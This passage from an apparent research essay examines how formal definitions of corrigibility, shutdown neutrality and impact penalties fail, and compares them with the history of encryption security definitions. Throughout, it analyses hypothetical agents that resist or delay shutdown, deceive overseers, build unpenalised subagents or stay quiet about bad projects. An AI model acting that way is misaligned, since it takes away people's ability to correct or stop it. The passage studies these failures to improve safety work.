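The choice of what to formalise gives some evidence that they do. In Soares and colleagues' informal account of corrigibility, the agent should not deceive its programmers and should repair broken safety measures, but neither requirement is listed separately among the paper's five desiderata for the shutdown button. Carey and Everitt cover repair, but they restrict themselves to one yes-or-no instruction and note that a direct formalisation of corrigibility would probably need a formal account of intent. Majka and El-Mhamdi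 point out that earlier mathematical work on proxies also simplified the problem, by assuming that the error was independent of the aim. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) reviews several papers on Goodhart's law and finds that none directly addresses which formal models would be informative about the most serious risks.

Against this, researchers have been quick to publish failures of their own definitions, which they presumably would not do if they kept definitions only for their theorems. Soares and colleagues included the examples of the arm and the runaway machinery in the paper that set out the formal problem. Turner accepted Armstrong's counterexample, and Krakovna and colleagues changed their minds about which baseline to use.

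Provability therefore seems to influence which parts of an aim researchers define more than whether they keep a definition that has been refuted. This is a guess, because researchers rarely publish definitions they abandoned as unprovable.

### How encryption replaced a definition that was too weak

Cryptographers have faced a similar problem. In the 1980s they began to define secure public-key encryption with a game. An attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, and must identify which one was encrypted. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than guessing. Because the attacker can encrypt any message with the public key, this is security against *chosen plaintexts*.

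ElGamal encryption meets the definition, under the standard assumption that a certain problem in number theory is hard. But someone who intercepts an encrypted bid can double the bid without reading it, by doubling one of the two numbers in the ciphertext. The definition restricts only what an attacker can learn, so it doesn't rule out this kind of change.

A stronger definition, *chosen-ciphertext security*, appeared around 1990. In its game, the attacker may also ask for the decryption of any ciphertext except the one they are trying to break. ElGamal does not meet this definition, because the attacker can turn that ciphertext into an encryption of twice the message, ask for its decryption and halve the answer.

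Many people considered chosen-ciphertext security too demanding, since real systems do not decrypt messages for strangers. In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that some systems revealed enough about decrypted messages to be attacked. Web servers using the encryption protocol SSL returned an error if a decrypted message had the wrong format. An attacker could work out the original message by sending a server around a million altered versions of a recorded ciphertext and noting which ones caused errors. The format had no security proof even under the weaker definition, so no proof had misled anyone. But the attack showed that the stronger definition covered attacks that could really happen, and chosen-ciphertext security became the usual standard for new schemes.

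Three things made the change possible. Nobody could dispute the failure, because an attacker either recovers the message or does not. The new definition includes the old one, so any scheme that meets it also resists chosen-plaintext attacks. There was also a practical alternative, because Ronald Cramer and Victor Shoup published a usable scheme with a security proof in the same year. Practice changed more slowly than theory. Many servers kept the old format with patches, and researchers were still finding vulnerable ones in 2017.

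Alignment research partly resembles cryptography in this respect. Its counterexamples are small calculations that anyone can check, and researchers generally accept them. But fixing one failure often brings back an old one or creates a new one. Counting gains in an impact penalty protects the off switch but brings back the vase problem. Causal indifference deals with the machinery but gives the agent a reason to stop people from using bombs. Alignment also has no agreed equivalent of an attacker recovering the message. When an agent acts without asking and the user benefits on average, researchers can reasonably disagree about whether anything has gone wrong. And no known alignment design has the standing of Cramer and Shoup's encryption scheme, which meets a strong definition of security under assumptions most experts accept.

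### Whether the targets ask too much

The targets discussed so far permit too much, but Thorstad argues that shutdown targets can also rule out too much. His version of the shutdown problem drops the requirement that an agent never cause a shutdown request, because he does not think it bad for an agent to encourage shutdown if its own actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. This seems right for an agent that honestly reports a danger, but it is less reassuring for one that does damage until somebody presses the button. A good definition would have to distinguish between the two.

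Thorstad's main example is a method by Carissa Cullen, Elliott Thornley and others, who train agents to have no preference between histories of different lengths. An agent that has no preference about how long it runs has no reason to resist shutdown. The researchers score *neutrality* by how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the available lengths, and *usefulness* by how many coins it collects compared with the most it could have collected in the same time.

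Suppose that a short game offers one coin and that pressing a button extends the game so that the agent can collect two. A neutral agent presses the button half the time. It gets one coin out of one or two out of two, so its usefulness score is

0.5 × 1/1 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 1,

which is perfect. But it collects 1.5 coins on average, whereas an ordinary agent always presses the button and collects 2. If the longer game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5. Thorstad calls the loss a *safety tax* and notes that it can grow without limit as the longer game gets richer. Cullen and colleagues know that their score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

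The objection shows that a measure of performance can fail to capture what it is meant to measure as easily as a measure of safety can. How much it counts against the method is less clear. With two lengths, the agent never loses more than half of the coins, though the share can be larger with more lengths. In this game the agent gets the extra coins by delaying shutdown, which the designers want it to have no interest in doing. The loss is harder to justify when people would be glad for the agent to continue. Thorstad argues more broadly that the loss is justified only if agents would otherwise resist shutdown when it matters, and he finds the evidence for that thin.

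A more favourable view is that a precise failure is progress, because it reveals part of the aim that nobody had written down. Carey and Everitt's definition supports this view. It includes subagents, which addresses the machinery example, and it has a vigilance condition, which addresses causal indifference's failure to keep people informed.

This is a good argument for publishing counterexamples but a weaker one for relying on the repaired definition. Each counterexample adds a requirement, but someone still has to state it in terms that a designer can check. Vigilance is hard to check because it refers to the human's true utility. A longer list of requirements also doesn't show how many are still missing.

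### Checks on a definition

The cases suggest some tests that researchers could run before they rely on a new target. The most valuable is to prove that whatever meets the target has the intended property. Safety depends on this claim, but papers usually prove only that a design meets its target. Carey and Everitt do prove a theorem of this kind, showing that a shutdown-instructable agent leaves the human no worse off than the neutral level. The property must be defined independently of the target, or the proof will be circular. Even a failed attempt may help. Anyone who tried to prove that a perfectly consistent probe tracks the truth would soon have noticed that no step of the proof could use the truth.

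Another test is to let the agent build other agents. Its possible actions should include picking up parts and writing programs, not just a labelled action whose products are assumed to be safe. Utility indifference and attainable utility preservation fail this test, and the theorems of Hudson and Nayebi pass it only by assumption.

Researchers should also vary what the human and the machine each know. They can give the machine a fact that the human lacks, then do the reverse, and then limit what the machine can report. They should try several amounts of information, because in the file-deletion games the machine sometimes deferred less to a better-informed user. The same test exposes the agent that meets Carey and Everitt's three conditions but keeps quiet about a bad project.

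An easier test, which follows from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result, is to add an option that meets the target, violates the aim and gives the agent very slightly more reward. If the agent takes that option no matter how small the extra reward is, the target gives no weight to the missing part of the aim.

These tests come from failures that researchers have already found, so they will be best at catching similar ones. An impact penalty with the starting-state baseline leads an agent to take away a person's sushi in a world with no subagents and no secrets. Of these tests, only trying to prove the converse would have a good chance of catching this failure, and only if the definition of harm included losing a meal.
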